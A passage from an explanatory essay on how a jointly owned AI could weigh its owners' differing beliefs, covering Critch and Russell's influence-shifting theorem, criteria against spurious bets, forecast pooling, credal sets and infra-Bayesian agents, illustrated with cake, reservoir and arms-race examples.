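They then put the same robot on a slippery lake, and its first move went wrong. The optimist had given that event a probability of zero, so the optimist's weight fell to zero and the robot headed for goal 2. No later evidence could have restored the weight, because zero times anything is zero. A stakeholder can avoid this by giving the other's model some probability of being correct. If Alice gives Bob's whole model a 10% chance of being correct, her probability for any run of readings is at least a tenth of his, so her weight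 relative to his can never fall below a tenth of its starting value.

Desai and colleagues also tracked what the losing stakeholder would expect to get as the plan unfolded, because a party that expects little more from the machine may be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point on the robot's path, they ran 100 simulations in that stakeholder's own model. The pessimist's expectations held up until the robot turned towards goal 1, then dropped sharply. The optimist lost all hope at the first slip.

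The experiments show that the program behaves as the theorem requires, but they give little evidence about whether anyone would want such a machine. The conference's reviewers liked the idea, which one called "conceptually genius", more than the evidence for it (NIPS, 2018). They wanted more experiments, including some in which the robot could not see everything, because this robot always knew its own position. One objected to the term "reinforcement learning", since the machine computes its plan from models it already has instead of learning by trial and error. Two doubted that the machine could get the owners' beliefs. People may refuse to reveal them, or may not have precise probabilities to reveal.

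One reviewer also thought that people would reject a Pareto-optimal plan that is unfair to them and accept a fairer one that leaves some gains unclaimed. The cake bet is fair when Alice and Bob sign it, since each expects 27, but it becomes unfair once the robot has seen the cake. The theorem can accommodate people who dislike this unfairness because utilities apply to whole histories. Bob can assign low utility to any outcome where one person gets everything, and the robot would then bet less. But the theorem can't accommodate people who would reject a plan they expect to be better because they want the procedure to follow some other rule.

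### Betting with influence

Critch mainly interprets the theorem to mean that the machine settles bets between its owners. In his example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice can sensibly ask the machine to favour her values if they appear and Bob's if they don't, and both will be pleased with the arrangement when they sign it. A Pareto-optimal policy already includes every such bet that both owners would accept.

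He also considers taking the hidden coin literally. The machine is then unsure which of two packages of facts and values is correct, so evidence for Alice's facts is also evidence that her values are the right ones. Philosophers usually think this confuses what is with what ought to be, and Critch calls the interpretation a bit unnatural. But he points out that many people say they can answer moral questions by observing the world. If a person's mind were a compromise between several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, then shifting weight towards one of them might feel like discovering a moral truth. He offers no evidence that minds work this way.

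Demski half-jokingly calls the result a "futarchy theorem". Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that citizens vote on what they value while betting markets decide which policies would achieve it. Citizens who lose a bet under Hanson's scheme lose money but keep their vote, whereas losers under Critch's lose some of their say over what the machine pursues. Demski finds this harsh, but expects that people would not bet away their whole share and that the winners would want to look after the losers. Whether either happens depends on the stakeholders' utilities. Someone who dreads having no influence will bet less, but a rational Alice will still accept ruin in a future she considers nearly impossible.

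Critch does not recommend the rule either. He told Filan that the result describes what Pareto optimality implies, and that he did not think people should build machines that way. He is interested in Pareto optimality because negotiators who settle for a worse plan may lose a side that a better one would have kept in, and he worries that with powerful AI this could lead to war. But a Pareto-optimal machine will also keep taking influence away from people who were wrong about the world when they signed, and who may have agreed to cooperate only because of that mistake. He thought the most likely harm from his paper was that somebody would apply the formula as it stands to people who had not understood that they could lose influence this way.

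Critch compared the problem to the stock market, which rewards good forecasting and so moves wealth to institutions that can afford the best forecasts. He told Filan that people from several research groups had taken an interest in the paper, but that no whole lab had worked on it.

### What the owners must know

The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners with the same prior cannot disagree if their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. So Critch's owners must have begun with different priors. Critch considers this realistic because people differ in their genes and cultures long before they negotiate.

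Critch is more doubtful about the common knowledge assumption. Two people arguing about privacy from AI systems might narrow their dispute to whether people without privacy would end up distressed, and still mean different things by "distressed". In Critch's experience, longer conversation always turns up some confusion or missing information behind a lasting disagreement. This is a problem for his theorem, which applies to owners who still disagree after they have finished talking. Critch and Russell weaken the condition slightly, requiring only a persistent disagreement that the machine cannot resolve by mediating between the owners. They leave ways of helping owners reach that point to future work.

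Private information makes the bets seem a worse idea. Suppose Ben's figure of 50% comes from a hydrologist's report that Ana has not read. If she knows about the report, she should treat his figure as evidence and move her own towards it before signing. If she doesn't, she is betting against someone better informed, and a Pareto-optimal policy will include the bet because she wants to make it. Critch suggests that owners could trade information for influence, so that Ana might accept a lower starting weight in return for the report. Each owner could state what they would believe given any belief of the other's, and they could then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. There may be several such pairs, and he does not say how to choose between them. He told Filan that beliefs differ from preferences here, because a good arrangement should leave people's preferences alone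 but can give everyone the same facts.

The policy also relies on the beliefs people had when they signed. It updates those beliefs on the machine's readings as an ideal reasoner would, but people also change their minds by thinking. If Ana thinks it over and decides that 80% was never reasonable, the machine still uses the old figure, and she continues to lose influence because of a view she no longer has. Critch considers this a major shortcoming of the framework. The theorem also assumes that owners report their beliefs truthfully, though an owner may gain by misreporting them.

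### Staying in after losing

Once the robot has seen red, Bob knows he will get no cake and would prefer to renegotiate, but Alice would prefer to hold him to the deal. Critch and Russell say that implicit bets could make contracts more attractive, provided the parties still honour the contracts after the bets are settled. The owners also still live in the world where the robot operates, and the model leaves out anything they might do to the robot.

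*Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns* (Beker and Espino, 2015) models an economy where people disagree about how likely good times are to last. Anyone can walk away from their obligations at any time, but must then live on their own income forever. The best available arrangements are those that nobody ever wants to leave. The weights on different people still change with events, but everyone's consumption stays above some minimum. A permanently pessimistic person survives, whereas a market with full enforcement would have driven them out. Beker and Espino set the pessimist's beliefs so that the model would match the tendency of American stock returns to keep moving in the same direction in the short run. The model then also did well at matching the tendency of returns to reverse over longer periods.

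The same limit changes the cake bet. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each call off the deal after the robot has read the colour but before it acts, and that calling it off is worth 10 to each of them. Bob will then call off any deal that gives him nothing after a red reading. The best the robot can do for Alice is to flip a fair coin to decide whether to give her the whole cake or split it. That is worth 25 to her and 10 to Bob, which is just enough for him to stay in the deal. With the roles reversed after a green reading, each expects 23.5 at the start. This is more than the 20 from always splitting and less than the 27 from a bet that both are sure to honour.

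The loser's protection therefore depends on what leaving would be worth at the time. A government that could still build its own AI after a few bad years would keep a good deal of influence over a shared one. But if it had given up its laboratories and chips to join the project, leaving would be worth very little, and the weights could shift against it almost without limit.

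## How the choice of beliefs changes the bargain

In the reservoir example, scoring the plans by each neighbour's own forecast changed the odds of a lottery between two plans. The choice of beliefs can also reverse the ranking of two plans, change how much each side gets, or leave the two sides with no plan that both would accept.

### The cake bet under one model

Alice and Bob liked their cake bet because each gave a 90% chance to the colour that would bring them the whole cake. If they instead give the robot one world model with a 50% chance of a red reading, the bet is worth half of 30, or 15, to each of them. Splitting the cake is still worth 20 to each, so it now ranks above the bet.

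No other shared probability makes the bet better than half a cake for both Alice and Bob. If the model gives red a probability of $q$, the bet is worth $30q$ to Alice and $30(1-q)$ to Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them, so Alice prefers the bet only if $q$ is above two-thirds, and Bob prefers it only if $q$ is below one-third. The two values of the bet always add up to 30, while two half cakes are worth 40 in total, so under any single model the bet gives the pair 10 fewer units of utility.

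Nash bargaining reverses the choice in the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob get no cake if they fail to agree, so both no-deal scores are zero. Under a shared model, no plan gives them more than 40 in total, so the product of their gains is at most 20 × 20 = 400, which splitting the cake achieves. When each of them scores plans by their own beliefs, their expected scores total at most 54, and the bet achieves the highest possible product, 27 × 27 = 729.

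The shared model also gives the robot no reason to look at the colour. Neither owner cares about it, so a plan that depends on it can do no better than a lottery with the same odds. But Ana and Ben's drought clause can be useful even if they agree about the chance of a dry summer, because the weather changes how much water matters to each of them.

Alice and Bob each sign expecting the other to bear the loss, but they cannot both be right about what the bet adds. If Alice is right about the camera, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob, so she gains 7 over splitting and he loses 17.

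### Dividing ten units

A forecast can also change how much each side gets when the plan contains no bet. Suppose governments A and B are dividing ten units of benefit from a joint AI project, and each unit is worth the same to whoever gets it. If A gets $x$ units, Nash bargaining chooses the $x$ that maximises

$$(x - d_A)(10 - x - d_B)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the no-deal payoffs. The two brackets always add up to $10 - d_A - d_B$, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each side therefore gets its no-deal payoff plus half of whatever is left, which gives A

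$$x = \frac{10 + d_A - d_B}{2}$$

| Forecast of what happens without a deal | $d_A$ | $d_B$ | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model that favours A | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Shared model that favours neither | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Shared model that favours B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Own beliefs, each side expects 4 for itself | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Own beliefs, each side expects 6 for itself | 6 | 6 | no deal | no deal |

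Government A gets 7 of the ten units under one shared model and 3 under another, although neither government's goals have changed. The difference comes entirely from the forecast of who would win an arms race, which will never happen if the deal goes ahead. The governments may therefore never find out which model was right. The machine's later observations can show who predicted the weather better, but they may reveal little about who would have won the arms race.

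Scoring a plan by each side's own beliefs ignores what each side thinks the other would get without a deal. If each expects 4 for itself and nothing for its rival, they divide the units equally, but each believes that a correct calculation would have given it 7. If the shared model matched one side's forecast, that side would get 7 units, and the other would have to accept a forecast it thinks is wrong.

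### When both sides expect to win

If two governments are dividing ten units and each expects to get 6 without a deal, they can't agree when plans are scored by each government's own beliefs, because no division gives both at least 6. With a shared model, a deal is possible whenever the payoffs it predicts for the two governments without a deal total less than ten.

Suppose governments A and B have 10 units to divide, but an arms race would use up 2 and leave the winner with the other 8. Each government thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, so each expects 6 units from racing. In any single model, their chances of winning add up to 100% and their expected payoffs from racing add up to 8, so cooperation saves 2 units for them to share. If the model gives A a probability $p$ of winning, Nash bargaining gives A $1 + 8p$ units, which is 3 units at 25%, 5 at 50% and 7 at 75%.

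Even with a shared model, the governments have to sign the plan. If the model gives A a 50% chance of winning the race, the solver's plan gives each side 5 units, and a government that privately expects 6 units from the race will refuse. A shared model therefore prevents this breakdown only if it changes what the governments believe.

Economists have long blamed failed negotiations on this kind of optimism, especially in lawsuits, where both the plaintiff and the defendant may expect to win. Yildiz (2003), in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, shows that the usual argument depends on the negotiation having only two rounds. Suppose two people can split a dollar today or 60 cents tomorrow, and nothing after that. Each is certain of making tomorrow's offer. Whoever makes that offer can take all 60 cents, because the other person would get nothing by refusing. Each therefore demands at least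 60 cents today. These demands add up to more than a dollar, so the two fail to agree.

Now suppose the talks last four days, the dollar loses 40% of its value each day, and each person is still certain of making all the remaining offers. On day three they would fail to agree, just as in the two-day case. On day two, both would therefore know that refusing means waiting until day four, when only 36% of the current value will be left. Whoever makes the offer on day two could give the other person 36% and keep 64%. So on day one, each expects to get about 38 cents by waiting, which is 64% of the 60 cents left on day two. Both can have that much today, so they settle at once.

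Yildiz proves a general version of this result. If both sides know that their optimism about future offers will last long enough, they agree immediately, because each can hope to get less from a side that will still be optimistic later. The theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and don't revise their forecasts of later rounds as the talks go on. The evidence on optimism is mixed. Yildiz notes that Farber and Bazerman (1989) concluded optimism could not explain how often parties settled before two kinds of arbitration.

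The theorem is less reassuring in an arms race, because a government can start one without its rival's consent. Yildiz considers two people who each expect to have a valuable outside option tomorrow and expect the other to have none. If each expects to get 60% of what they are bargaining over tomorrow, and a day's delay reduces its value by 10%, each demands 54% today, so they cannot agree however many days the talks could last.

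Optimistic parties may also delay agreement because each expects events during the talks to persuade the other side. For example, a government that expects next year's tests to impress its rival has a reason not to sign this year. Yildiz studies this cause of delay in a later paper.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Own-belief scoring treats the cake bet as a gain because both owners want it. Mongin (2015) rejects this reasoning in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, using the example of a poor country that could get a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away their old way of life. The rest value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Mongin argues that the international organisation that would pay for the bridge should give their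 agreement no weight.

Mongin argues that an outside decision-maker needs reasons for preferring one option to another, and that people's preferring something is not itself a reason. A decision-maker who may consider only people's preferences and their reasons for them must therefore rely on the reasons. The two groups' reasons contradict each other, so the decision-maker has no reason to build the bridge. Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, and his argument does not depend on anyone being irrational.

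People can also agree on a plan only because their beliefs conflict. In an example that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler published in 2004, two men agree to a duel because each is confident of winning, although they have opposite preferences about who should win. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) says that their disagreements about beliefs and tastes "cancel out". The obituary *Philippe Mongin* describes two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two camps that both support a two-thirds voting rule because each believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters. Stakeholders choosing how to approve an AI's plans could make the same mistake.

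The cake bet is a clear case of spurious unanimity, since Alice wants it because she expects red and Bob because he expects green. Mongin's argument removes their agreement as a reason for the robot to bet, but it doesn't imply that the robot should split the cake. He says that the decision-maker is not committed to the opposite preference either.

Mongin also shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice, if two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many bets that both would accept for contradictory reasons. Human negotiators would find few of these bets, but an AI that searches every policy could find many.

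*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts impossibility theorems that Hylland and Zeckhauser proved in 1979 and Mongin proved in the 1990s. Under these theorems, if people disagree about probabilities, a group that respects every unanimous preference and maximises expected utility must follow a dictator.

How far Mongin's argument applies to a jointly owned AI depends on the AI's role. Mongin distinguishes the claim that unanimous preferences show which option is better from the democratic claim that the people's decisions are legitimate because the people made them. He thinks spurious unanimity causes some trouble for the democratic claim, but not enough to call it into question. So his argument counts against a solver that treats Alice and Bob's enthusiasm for the bet as evidence that it is good for them. It counts much less against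 a robot that only carries out a contract they have signed.

### Two tests for a bet

Economists have tried to keep the useful part of unanimous agreement and discard the rest. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) starts from a bet on oil between Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. They agree that she will get both dollars if it does and he will get both if it doesn't. Each expects to end up with $1.33, but no single probability would give both of them an expected gain.

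In their other example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but is unwilling to risk her own money. An investor puts the chance at only 30% but agrees to provide the $1 million it needs in return for half of the $10 million profit if the company succeeds. On these terms, the investor gains on average whenever the chance of success is above one in six, and the founder risks nothing, so the deal does not depend on their disagreement about the odds.

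Their *no-betting* criterion separates the two cases. A new plan beats an old one if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and if at least one probability distribution would make them all prefer it if they shared that distribution. Nobody has to hold this distribution, and it doesn't have to lie between the parties' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues reason that if each person can be wrong, they can all be wrong at once.

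To apply the second condition, a solver needs the parties' utilities but not their beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable distribution exists exactly when every weighted average of the parties' utilities is higher under the new plan in at least one possible event. In the cake example, no such distribution exists, because with equal weights Alice and Bob's average utility is 15 from the bet, whether the reading is red or green, and 20 from splitting.

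The bet therefore does not beat splitting under this criterion, but the criterion does not rank splitting above the bet either, because both owners prefer the bet by their own beliefs. The bet does pass if the only alternative is that nobody gets any cake, since each owner gains 15 at a shared probability of 50%. So a solver that compares plans only with the no-deal outcome would not rule out the bet.

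*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the new plan under each party's beliefs in turn. The start-up deal passes this test too. The cake bet fails because it is worth only 3 to Bob under Alice's beliefs. The bet also remains unranked against splitting.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, wanted a criterion for identifying bad bets. They tell a story in which two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, disagreed about whether a pillow's filling was natural or artificial. Stiglitz was 90% sure it was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure it was artificial. They bet $100 and agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to find out. Each expected a profit of $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever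 was right.

A plan is *belief-neutral* inferior to another if it gives lower total welfare under every reasonable belief. By default, the reasonable beliefs are the parties' own and all mixtures of them. If Alice and Bob count equally, the cake bet is inferior to splitting, because its total welfare is 30 instead of 40 at every probability from 10% to 90%. It remains inferior as long as neither of them has more than about 71% of the total weight. Beyond that, the plans are unranked. If Alice has 80% of the weight, for example, the bet gives higher weighted welfare than splitting under her belief but lower under Bob's.

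The criterion also has a version without weights, in which a plan is inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. At Alice's 90%, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A lottery that gives her the whole cake with a 70% chance and otherwise splits it is also worth 27 to her but 6 to Bob. Similar alternatives exist at every other probability in the range, so the bet is inefficient. Splitting the cake is efficient throughout the range.

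To reach this stronger conclusion, Brunnermeier and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that whoever applies the criterion knows some of the beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, but not whose. They set aside disagreements that come only from different starting beliefs. But Critch assumes that the owners in his model reason perfectly from different starting beliefs, so the assumption is false for those owners. Real governments probably disagree for both reasons, and a mediator would need some evidence of distortion before using the criterion to overrule them.

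Both criteria give less guidance when the disputed fact determines whether the plan is worthwhile at all. Brunnermeier and colleagues change the pillow story so that Wilson thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would bring a $100 benefit. Cutting it open creates value by Wilson's beliefs but wastes money by Stiglitz's, so the criteria don't rank the plans. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening if no plan is efficient under every reasonable belief. Two governments that disagree about whether an AI project would prevent a catastrophe are in a similar position.

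The tests are also harder to apply if people don't have exact probabilities. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the no-betting criterion may then be too narrow. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), spurious unanimity can remain even when people share a range of probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob both adopt the range from 10% to 90% for red. Each must then allow that the bet might be the better plan for them, but no single probability in the range makes it better for both.

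### The case for letting people bet

Negotiators often recommend bets to save a deal. A contingent contract leaves some terms open until the parties know how a disputed event turns out, as when a company ties its chief executive's pay to its share price. The parties can then sign even if their forecasts differ. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that negotiators are most likely to find such agreements if they explore their differences thoroughly and treat them as a problem to solve. They expect this to happen less often if negotiators' concern for the relationship is out of balance with their concern about having to justify the result.

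A contract of this kind can bring the two governments that each expect 6 units from an arms race to an agreement. Suppose inspectors could test both sides' systems and establish which would have won. The governments agree to give 9 units to that side and 1 to the other. Each thinks it has a 75% chance of getting the 9, so each expects 7 units and signs. This is consistent with Yildiz's *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, which shows that immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if the parties can write every Pareto-optimal deal throughout the talks. Yildiz says that excessive optimism can otherwise make delay necessary.

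The contract also avoids the objections to betting. Whichever side would have won, each government gets one unit more than the race would have given it, 9 instead of 8 or 1 instead of 0. Both gain at every shared probability, so the contract passes the no-betting, stricter and belief-neutral tests. It gives A $1 + 8p$ units on average, the same as Nash bargaining in a shared model, without anyone having to settle what $p$ is. The loser also has a reason to honour the contract after the test, because it knows that a race would leave it with nothing.

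Own-belief scoring would go further and give the winner all ten units, since each side would then expect 7.5. The extra unit each side stakes is a pure bet, because no shared probability would make both sides prefer the ten-unit prize to the nine-unit one. Staking it also removes the loser's reason to stay in the contract. The no-betting criterion therefore rejects only this last unit and keeps the part of the contract that prevents the race. The contract requires a test that both governments accept and that reveals the winner without a race, and such a test may be hard to devise.

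Some economists would let the governments stake the last unit too. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why society should stop two consenting adults from betting when they know they disagree and harm nobody else. He thinks their shared wish to trade is a better guide than any rule that judges their gains by one set of probabilities. He sees tastes and sincere beliefs as personal, and thinks overriding either is paternalistic.

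Duffie adds that an observer may be unable to tell beliefs from tastes. Bob behaves as if green were nine times as likely as red, but he would behave the same way if he thought the colours equally likely and cared nine times as much about cake when the reading was green. A solver that learns only from his choices cannot distinguish these cases, so a ban on bets might override a genuine preference.

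Gilboa and colleagues reply that the difference between beliefs and tastes is real even if choices do not reveal it. If Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, neither is mistaken, but they cannot both be right about the camera. People also ask experts for probabilities but not for advice on what their own tastes should be. The practical difficulty may also be smaller for a jointly owned AI than for a financial regulator. Critch's robot needs each owner's beliefs and utilities as separate inputs, so it could check for a bet directly if the owners have reported both accurately.

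Brunnermeier and colleagues admit that their criterion is paternalistic, but say its paternalism is limited. It doesn't rule out putting all one's savings into one company's shares, because it applies only to conflicts between people's beliefs. They also argue that a bettor harms the other party according to the bettor's own beliefs, since Stiglitz expects Wilson to lose more than Stiglitz gains. One of the three dislikes calling this an externality, the economist's word for a cost that falls on someone else. Duffie's defence also sets aside harm to third parties, and so leaves out much of what matters in a bargain between governments, whose citizens would live with a lost bet that few of them had agreed to.

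Even people who accept some restriction on betting may find it hard to apply one consistently. Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, consider a regulator that meets three conditions. The regulator approves any trade that people with the same beliefs all want. If it approves several such trades separately, it also approves them together. If it approves two unrelated trades together, it also approves each of them alone. They prove that only a regulator that approves every trade the parties want can meet all three conditions.

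Their proof can use the oil bet with two more people, Cai and Djal, who both dislike risk. Cai will have $2 if the oil price is high and 10 cents if it is low, and Djal will have the reverse. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and Djal shares Bill's. Cai can insure himself by paying Ann a dollar if the price is high and receiving a dollar from her if it is low, and Djal can make the opposite trade with Bill. The two people in each trade have the same beliefs, so the regulator approves both trades, separately and together. But the two trades together leave everyone with the same money as if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal had insured each other. The regulator must therefore approve that combination, and so must approve Ann and Bill's bet alone.

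The no-betting criterion avoids this conclusion by violating the condition on approving trades together. Ann gains on average only if a high oil price is more likely than not, and Bill only if it is less likely than not, so there is no shared probability under which all four people gain. A bargaining solver that applied the criterion would reject the whole package, including Cai's and Djal's insurance. It would have to look for another plan, such as one in which Cai and Djal insure each other and Ann and Bill keep their dollars.

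## Combining several world models

After a test rejects bad bets, the solver still has to score the remaining plans, and the parties may forecast those plans' results differently. The solver can average the parties' beliefs into a common forecast, or keep them all and choose a plan that gives acceptable results under each one. If the parties can wait, shared evidence may also bring their forecasts closer together.

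### Averaging the forecasts

Two governments are considering a treaty to ban secret AI projects. Government A puts the chance that inspections would work at 90%, and government B puts it at 50%. *Pooling* merges such figures by a formula. The simplest formula is the *linear* pool, a weighted average:

$$P(\omega) = w_A P_A(\omega) + w_B P_B(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is one complete way that things could turn out, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, 90% and 50% become 70%. The *logarithmic* pool multiplies the probabilities instead, after raising each to the power of its owner's weight:

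$$P(\omega) = c\,P_A(\omega)^{w_A} P_B(\omega)^{w_B}$$

The constant $c$ makes the combined probabilities add up to 1. The calculation is easier in odds. A's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and B's 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3, so the combined odds are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), logarithmic pooling typically does better on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts' low probabilities. Linear pooling also has a good record, and often beats elaborate methods that overfit past data. But logarithmic pooling can give low probabilities too much weight. If A gives an outcome a probability of zero, the pooled probability is zero whatever B thinks. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) define the formula only for people who give every outcome a probability above zero.

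The two pools also differ when news arrives. Suppose a trial inspection fails, and both governments think a failure is three times as likely if inspections don't work. A's odds that inspections work fall from 9 to 3, or 75%, and B's fall from 1 to one-third, or 25%. The linear pool of these new figures is 50%. But a machine that pooled the old figures first and then updated would go from 70% to about 44%. The logarithmic pool gives 50% in either order. Dietrich and List call this property *external Bayesianity*, and warn that without it, someone who controls the timing of news can change the group's opinion.

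The linear pool's answer depends on whether the machine pools before or after updating on the trial, because a machine that pools first treats A's and B's beliefs as rival theories. The failed trial counts against A's theory, so A's weight drops from 50% to 37.5%. This resembles the shifting weights in Critch's theorem, but here A loses influence only over the forecast, and the solver can keep giving A's goals the same weight as before.

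The logarithmic pool has a different weakness. Its result depends on how finely the parties divide the possibilities. Suppose both governments now give inspections a 50% chance of working. If inspections fail, A expects the cause to be poor satellites and B expects it to be bribed inspectors, so A gives failure from poor satellites 49% and failure from bribed inspectors 1%, while B gives the reverse. Pooling the three outcomes gives inspections a 78% chance of working, although both governments said 50%. Treating the two kinds of failure as one outcome brings the figure back to 50%, so whoever writes the list of outcomes can change the forecast.

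The linear pool gives 50% in both cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula passes both the test on the order of evidence and the test on dividing up outcomes. Some statisticians think this matters little, because a pooled forecast isn't anyone's actual belief and doesn't have to behave like one.

Both pools suit parties who have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently. Dietrich and List argue that if several experts each reach 90% from separate evidence, the group should go above 90%. Here they recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking roots, together with a fixed distribution that represents the starting point. If both governments started at 50% and then read different reports, their 90% and 50% combine to 90%, because B's report evidently left its estimate unchanged. So the same two figures can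 justify a combined estimate of 70%, 75% or 90%, depending on how the governments reached them.

Somebody also has to set the weights. Better forecasters deserve more weight if the aim is to track the truth, but equal weights may be better if the aim is to represent the parties fairly. Dietrich and List think fairness can justify linear pooling but accuracy cannot.

Recent work on combining language models' forecasts gets the weights in other ways. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) learns them from past forecasts. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), each forecaster's wager serves as its weight. Learning weights from past forecasts requires many questions with known answers, and an arms race that never happens will not provide one. Wagers would favour governments that can afford to lose them.

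A linear pool must also use the same weights for every event. If A's beliefs had more weight on satellites and B's on bribery, the pooled probabilities might not add up to 1. A model built from parts can avoid this problem by pooling each part separately, such as the chance of bribery given a weak inspectorate, and then multiplying the results.

### Keeping every model

A credal set avoids choosing weights. In the version that Dalrymple's architecture would have used, the solver keeps all the parties' distributions, along with every mixture of them, and scores a plan by its worst expected utility:

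$$\underline{E}[U_i \mid \pi] = \min_{P \in C} E_P[U_i \mid \pi]$$

where $C$ is the credal set. Mixtures never change this score, because the average of several expected utilities cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Vanessa Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the idea with a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn. Someone with a single probability will pay up to that probability times the prize. With a prize of 100 and a range from 30% to 70%, a worst-case buyer will pay at most 30.

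If the chance of red can be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the cake bet guarantees Alice and Bob only 3 each under this rule. Splitting the cake guarantees each of them 20, so it wins. No single model gives them both only 3, because Alice's worst case is a 10% chance of red and Bob's is a 90% chance. The solver could instead take the worst case of their total utility. Splitting would still win, but the two methods would disagree if the whole cake were worth 50. The bet would then give a total utility of 50 in every model, against 40 for splitting, but would still guarantee each person only 5.

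Kolly and Segerie give two reasons for using credal sets. The modellers don't have to invent a probability that one scientific theory is right and its rival wrong, and a plan that passes has a guarantee in every theory in the collection. Credal sets cover known gaps, such as a market crash that everyone thinks possible but nobody can put odds on, but not possibilities that no modeller has thought of.

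Learning is harder with a credal set. The obvious method is to update each distribution by Bayes' rule and then find the new worst case, but this can make a machine abandon its plan. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and one ball is drawn. A ticket that wins on black or yellow has a two-thirds chance, while one that wins on red or yellow might have only a one-third chance, so the machine picks the first. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. There may be no black balls, so its ticket might now be worthless, while red still has at least a one-third chance. The machine now prefers the other ticket, even though yellow would have won on either.

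Stakeholders who agreed on every branch of a policy at the start would not want the machine to do this. Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesianism* prevents it by carrying forward the value the plan would have earned in the branches the news has ruled out. In the urn example, the machine still counts what yellow was worth, so it keeps its ticket. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) examines several other rules for updating credal sets and the conditions under which repeated updating stabilizes.

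In 2023 Kolly and Segerie knew of nobody who had run an infra-Bayesian simulation. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, for problems where the agent's choices don't change the situation. In their most informative experiment, the agent chose repeatedly between two options, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that did so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the 70% option also had a small chance of losing 1,000.

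When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure its world was safe suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from optimal play was about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Worst-case planning therefore protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but made it perform much worse when most worlds were safe.

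It may also be hard to compute. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that considers several hypotheses. Each hypothesis fixes some linear relations between the learner's action and the average outcome, and an adversary controls everything else. They found an efficient method for this case, with a total shortfall that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round therefore falls to about a tenth. Several small generalisations are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. A model of the world economy would be far more general than any of these problems.

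### Who may add a model

Worst-case scoring lets anyone who may add a world model veto the treaty. The treaty is worth 30 to each government if inspections work and nothing if they don't, while the status quo is worth 10 to each either way. A still puts the chance that inspections work at 90%, but B now puts it at 40%. The treaty is worth 27 in A's model and 12 in B's, so it beats the status quo in both. If a third party then adds a model with a 20% chance, the treaty's worst-case value falls to 6, below the status quo, and the solver rejects it. Any model with a chance below one-third would have the same effect.

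Other ways of using the three figures give different results:

| How the solver uses 90%, 40% and 20% | Score of the treaty | Result against a status quo of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 15 | approved |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | about 16 | approved |
| Average of the best and worst cases | 16.5 | approved |
| Worst case | 6 | rejected |
| Only models that all three accept | none | no score |

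With three equal weights in a linear pool, the third party couldn't block the treaty even by reporting 0%. In a logarithmic pool, it could block the treaty by reporting less than about 2%.

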